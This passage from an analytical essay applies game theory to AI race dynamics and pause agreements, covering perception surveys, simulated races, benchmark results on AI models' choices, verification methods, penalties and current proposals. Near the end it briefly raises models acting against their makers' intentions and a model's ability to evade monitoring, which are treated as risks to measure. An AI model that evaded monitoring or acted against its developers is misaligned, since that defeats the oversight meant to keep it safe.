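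For example, suppose two countries each value T, R, P and S at 3, 4, 2 and 1. This is a stag hunt, and both would like to disarm together. But each thinks the other values T at 4 and R at 3, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each therefore expects the other to arm, and arms too, since 2 is better than 1. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Each then sees the other arm, as it expected, and has no reason to correct its mistake.

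Even a partial mistake can lead a country to arm. With these payoffs, a country needs to be 50% sure that its rival will disarm before it disarms too. If it sees only a 30% chance that the rival wants mutual disarmament, it can be at most 30% sure that the rival will disarm, so it arms.

An obvious weakness of Plous's evidence is that politicians like to present themselves as peaceful and their enemies as aggressive. They would give the same answers in a real prisoner's dilemma if they were hiding what they wanted. The stand-ins may also have misjudged what Soviet leaders thought. The declarations don't remove the doubt, because governments write them for an audience. The survey shows that a perceptual dilemma was a plausible alternative to the standard model, but it doesn't establish that the United States or the Soviet Union would have stayed disarmed if the other had disarmed first.

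Whether an AI race is a perceptual dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma affects what a worried government should do. In a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) designed an experiment to compare two strategies. One matched what the other player did, and the other cooperated unconditionally for a while before matching. In a perceptual dilemma, the opening cooperation can show a rival that the player's intentions are better than it had assumed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would have no reason to reciprocate unless it feared losing future cooperation. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first and then negotiate is a gamble that the United States and China have misjudged each other's intentions.

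### What a survey of AI leaders would need to ask

A survey like Plous's could ask the heads of AI companies, and senior officials in Washington and Beijing, to rank the four outcomes for their own side and then guess how their rivals would rank them. Comparing each side's guesses with the other side's answers would show whether they misjudged each other.

The questions would have to be more exact than the public debate has been. They would have to define "pause", since Amodei rejects a halt but wants a slower pace. To compare T with R, respondents would have to suppose that inspectors had confirmed that every rival, including the Chinese ones, had stopped, and that nobody would punish a company that carried on. Researchers could identify the game from how respondents ranked the outcomes. To work out the required trust, they would also need to know how much better or worse respondents considered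 each outcome.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and the earlier figures from Altman, Amodei and Musk are single numbers, so they don't show how much danger each respondent thinks a second racer would add. That added danger distinguishes a stag hunt from harmony and a prisoner's dilemma from chicken, so respondents should give separate estimates of the risk from one racer and from two.

Honest answers would be hard to get. Only a handful of people run the leading AI companies, compared with a hundred senators, so promising them anonymity would mean little. A chief executive preparing a share sale would also have to consider legal advice about what to say. Researchers could ask senior staff what they expect their leaders to do, and compare all the answers with decisions that required a sacrifice, such as OpenAI's pauses. A study that couldn't recruit Chinese officials would have to rely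 on stand-ins, as Plous did.

### People and AI models in simulated races

A real test would require all of a developer's rivals to stop, so some researchers have watched people play out a race instead. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, participants act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games from 2020 to 2024. Players often reached international agreements but found it difficult to keep them robust, and races tended to destabilise the simulated world.

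These role-playing games are good at revealing moves that a four-cell payoff table leaves out, such as theft of a rival's work or a sudden crisis. They are much weaker evidence of how often real leaders would cooperate. The designers decide how dangerous the technology is and what winning brings, the players lose nothing if the world ends in the game, and the findings come from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled experiment. A facilitator could at least run the missing test by privately telling one team that every rival had stopped and observing its response.

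GT-HARMBENCH, a benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, tested 15 AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. Each model played against a copy of itself without communicating, and the two copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases overall.

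| Game | Average for all 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% |

Five of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. A player who cared only about its own payoff would do the opposite, because cooperating can be its best reply in a stag hunt but never in a prisoner's dilemma. These models were evidently responding to something besides the payoffs.

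The story strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected, which is the equilibrium move, about 91% of the time. Adding payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken lowered the rate of the best joint outcome by about 11 percentage points on average, although a few models hardly changed. An official asking one of these models for advice might therefore have received a different answer depending on whether the question was presented as a story or a table.

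These results bear more directly on AI agents that negotiate or make decisions for rival developers, although newer models may behave differently. They are not evidence of what Altman or Xi would do. The researchers also tried changing the rules for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended moves to both players raised the rate of the best joint outcome from 62% to about 93%. In chicken, however, letting the players exchange messages raised mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and letting them sign contracts raised crashes to 38%, because models that were told the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

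## How a pause would hold or fail under each game

After two developers agree to pause, either might cheat because it expects to win the race, or abandon the pause because it fears the other is cheating. Penalties discourage cheating and inspections reduce the fear of it, but how much of each a pause needs depends on the game. The models don't include a calculation of how large a penalty would have to be, so the figures below are derived from their payoffs.

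### Penalties in a prisoner's dilemma

When c is 1 in RAND's example, T is 7, R is 6, P is 5 and S is 3. If a country that accelerates can expect a penalty of f, T becomes 7 − f and P becomes 5 − f, while R and S stay the same.

- If f is above 1, T is below R. Neither country would break a pause that the other was keeping, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.
- If f is above 2, P is also below S. Each country does better to pause whatever its rival does, so pausing is dominant.

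Between 1 and 2 the game is a stag hunt, in which each country still has to trust the other.

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the actual penalties have to be above 2 and 4, and if they catch one in ten, above 10 and 20. In this example, winning the race is worth only 8 more than losing it, so even a penalty equal to that difference would be too small at the lower detection rate.

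Some penalties affect only a country that races alone. A consortium that shares its best models can shut out one member that cheats, but if every member leaves to race, there are no shared models to lose. Because such a penalty lowers T and leaves P at 5, it can make mutual restraint an equilibrium but can never make pausing dominant. With a penalty of 3, each country would still have to be 50% sure that the other was pausing before pausing made sense.

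### Assurance in a stag hunt

When c is 3, the payoffs are 5, 6, 3 and 1, and a pause can hold without a penalty if each country is at least 67% sure that the other will keep to it. An expected penalty of f for accelerating lowers the required trust to (2 − f)/c, so a penalty of 1 halves it to 33%.

| Expected penalty | Required trust if c = 1 | If c = 3 | If c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No level is enough | 67% | 20% |
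| 0.5 | No level is enough | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A penalty of 0.5 would not stop a country that wanted to win at c = 1. It could still preserve a pause between two countries that both estimated c at 3 and were each 60% sure the other would keep to it.

Inspections raise trust directly. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is pausing, and that inspectors catch half of all cheats and never accuse an honest country. In 100 such cases, the rival would be honest in 50 and cheat undetected in 25. If the inspectors find nothing, the country can therefore be 50/75, or 67%, sure that its rival is pausing, which is just enough. If it had started at 20%, the inspectors would have needed to catch about 88% of cheats to bring it to the same level.

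In a prisoner's dilemma, an inspection that found no cheating would not by itself keep anyone from racing, but inspections still help by making cheaters more likely to be penalized. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that without verification, states may have to forgo deals that would benefit them all, much as players in a prisoner's dilemma do. It points out that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

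### What inspectors could check

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not reliably check rules about the computations in one another's data centres in 2025, but could probably do so after a few years of serious work. They describe four kinds of technique:

- States can watch from outside, using satellites and intelligence to look for undeclared data centres or unusual demand for power.
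- Features inside AI chips can record or restrict what the chips do. Some already exist, but new ones would take years to design and spread.
- Separate devices, for example in the network equipment, can record the data that passes between chips. Engineers might design and install these within months.
- Inspectors can interview staff and visit sites. States could arrange this fairly quickly, but people are too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone.

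The hardest problem is proving that a computation obeyed the rules without revealing military or commercial secrets. In the scheme Harack and colleagues favour, hardware in a country's data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data and software the centre uses. The code reveals nothing about the original and would not match an altered version. The country later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there check that the originals match the codes, test whether the computation obeyed the rules, and give the rival only the result.

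This arrangement depends on inspectors knowing about every large data centre, so states would also need their own intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that a badly chosen combination of methods could create new weaknesses instead of covering old ones.

Companies could start with a simpler measure that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log all its computing and publish the share used for making AI more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They admit the basic method is too easy to cheat, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

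A company could also relabel its capabilities research as other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather have a definition that covers some harmless work than one that misses real capabilities research.

### Why trust is not enough in chicken

In the chicken example, T, R, P and S are 0.5, 0, −1 and −0.5, so either developer could gain 0.5 by breaking a mutual pause. An expected penalty above 0.5 removes that gain. Pausing was already the better response to a developer that races, so the penalty makes pausing the better choice whatever the other developer does, and neither has to trust the other.

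A smaller penalty also helps. In the equilibrium where neither side can predict the other, each races with probability 0.5 − f, where f is the penalty. A penalty of 0.25 cuts the chance of both racing from one in four to one in sixteen.

Inspections without penalties could do harm, because a clean report would reassure a developer that its rivals weren't racing and help it choose a safe moment to cheat.

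If the two sides had no way to punish each other, they could toss a coin to decide which one races. This would stop only one developer, but each would have an expected payoff of 0, the same as from a mutual pause. The loser would have no reason to ignore the result, since racing too would lower its payoff from −0.5 to −1.

### Pauses that nobody wants and pauses that need no treaty

In the deadlock example, where r is 0.25, each developer gets 0.5 if both race and 0 if both pause. An expected penalty above 0.75 would stop them, but neither would agree to it. People who share the danger without the benefits might still want to impose a penalty. In Conitzer's model, a country with no AI project gets −0.5 when two others race. Pressure for a pause would have to come from such countries, or from voters who did not expect to share the gains.

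In harmony, accurate information is enough for a pause to hold, so the most useful measures are tests, incident reports and published research. A penalty would give some protection against a developer that underestimated the danger.

### When the race lasts for many rounds

A country that cheats may also lose its rival's cooperation in future. Abraham and colleagues study this in a second version of their model, in which two countries choose their pace again in every round. AGI arrives in any given round with probability 1 − p. If it does, the countries receive the payoffs from the single-round game and the race ends. If it doesn't, each collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI, and they play again. The interim returns are:

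- C for each country if both keep to the slower pace
- D for each if both accelerate
- F for a country that accelerates alone, and E for its rival

Suppose first that each country has to fix its pace for the whole race. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F

where g is the expected gain from speed, which is 2 in the example. With c at 1 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint has to earn at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. Governments could help to create that difference by buying AI only from developers that kept to the agreement. With a 50% chance of AGI in each round, the difference has to be 1.

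Profits earned before AGI arrives can also undermine a pause that the danger would otherwise support. At c = 3 the single-round game is a stag hunt. But if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and accelerating alone earns 0.2 more per round than restraint, each country would accelerate even if it were sure that its rival would not.

Countries that can react to each other have another way to protect a pause. In a strategy called "grim trigger", both keep to the slower pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Rearranged, the condition that Abraham and colleagues give for restraint is

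c + p²(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)g + p(F − C)

The left side is the loss from cheating. The cheat can now expect the shared harm c whenever AGI arrives, and it gives up the interim returns that continued restraint would have brought. The right side is the gain from a single round's head start. Abraham and colleagues assign no values to the interim returns. If C, D and F are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, with c at 1, the results are:

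| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.38 | 2.62 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.74 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 70% | 1.46 | 1.03 | No |
| 90% | 1.82 | 1.00 | No |

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if played once, but when it is repeated, restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in each round. Repetition normally discourages cheating because the cheat gains once and is then punished in every later round, but here AGI may arrive and end the game before the rival can respond.

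A round lasts as long as a country takes to notice cheating and react. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a rival that reacts within a year can deter cheating. If the rival takes four years, AGI has a 59% chance of arriving first, and the threat of retaliation fails. Abraham and colleagues also assume that accelerating doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner. A secret project that used AI to speed up its own research would probably shorten the wait for AGI and weaken the threat further.

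Grim trigger has two other weaknesses. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, neither country has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both cheat. Because both expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the first. A pause with a fixed end date could fail in the same way. Under grim trigger, a single false accusation would also end cooperation permanently. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest country, the pause would have about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. Limited penalties that allowed an accused country to return to the agreement would be safer.

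### Current agreements and proposals

Governments and AI companies have signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine countries, with Britain and Japan among the additions. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

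The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies agreed to share information about serious incidents, and governments promised to give whistleblowers a safe way to report concerns.

These terms suit harmony, and they would be a reasonable first step in a stag hunt. But the Paris Call sets no limit on AI progress, so a company could keep every promise in it and race at full speed. Its rivals would learn something about how careful the company was, but not whether it was holding back. The Call also has no penalties of its own, which makes it too weak for a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA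 thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 is far stricter. It would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 leading chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. They would also ban some AI research, and check on researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The penalties begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and could extend to disrupting a project. The treaty might last for decades, and because it has no fixed end date, it avoids the problem of a known last round.

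In a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, a pause would need this combination of detection and punishment. In a stag hunt, the treaty's early stages, which are meant to build confidence and transparency, might be enough. The treaty would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China. They would be the first members of the council that runs it, so if one cheated, the other would have to lead the punishment and bear much of the burden.

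Scher and colleagues leave most chips in use so that people can keep today's AI. They admit that a country that openly broke the agreement might therefore build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to do so. In RAND's terms, this would lower the chance that the race ends before anyone can punish the cheat.

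Better algorithms could also make the limit on training obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so they want to restrict research too. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that the danger is closer, because Anthropic has revealed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply points out that its most powerful models may have used more.

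The treaty's biggest gap is political. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. They argue that the United States can't solve the problem alone, since a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, suggests that domestic regulation might be enough for a time if export controls and very strong cybersecurity protected the American lead.

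AI companies have been discussing limits they could adopt sooner. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

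The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the objections to a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, for example, but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. And a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models more likely to act against their makers' intentions. He also wants to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

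Shared limits of this kind suit a stag hunt, in which a company will hold back if it can see that its rivals are doing so. But a measure that companies can easily manipulate catches few cheats, so a good result should do little to convince a rival that a company is holding back. Kaplan's extra measures would make cheating harder, particularly if outsiders did the measuring. Amodei calls placing evaluators inside the companies the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will monitor figures such as the share of the company's research that AI leads and how the company divides its computing.

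The proposals still lack agreed numbers for their limits, penalties for crossing them and a way to include Chinese developers. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would sign a pause, watch its rivals slow down and then continue its own development.

### The cost of misjudging the game

Negotiators will not know for certain which game they are in. Suppose two countries are in RAND's stag hunt, with c at 3, but both think it is a prisoner's dilemma and race. Each gets 3 when it could have had 6 if both had paused. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with c at 1, a country that relies on its rival's promise and pauses alone gets 3 when it could have had 5 by racing.

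An expected penalty above 2 would prevent both mistakes, because it makes pausing dominant in either game. Negotiators who could secure such a penalty would not need to know which game their countries were playing. But a treaty with strong penalties may take years to negotiate, and two countries that needed only inspections might race in the meantime. They could reduce this risk by starting inspections while they negotiated the penalties.

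Confusing a stag hunt with chicken is a worse mistake, because the two games reward opposite tactics. A vow to race might make a rival yield in chicken, but it would make the rival race in a stag hunt. If inspectors confirmed a pause, a rival in a stag hunt would be reassured, while a rival in chicken would learn that it could safely race.

Governments could also be wrong about whether a pause is worthwhile. In Conitzer's model, if r is 0.25, two developers that pause needlessly give up 0.5 each. If r is 1.5 and the damage adds up, two developers that race lose 2 each. If these were the only two possibilities, a mutual pause would be the better choice whenever the second had more than a 20% chance of being true.

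Developers could restart after a mistaken pause once they knew more, but they might have no chance to correct a mistaken decision to race. People would still miss the benefits of AI during the pause, and some would die of diseases that AI might have cured.
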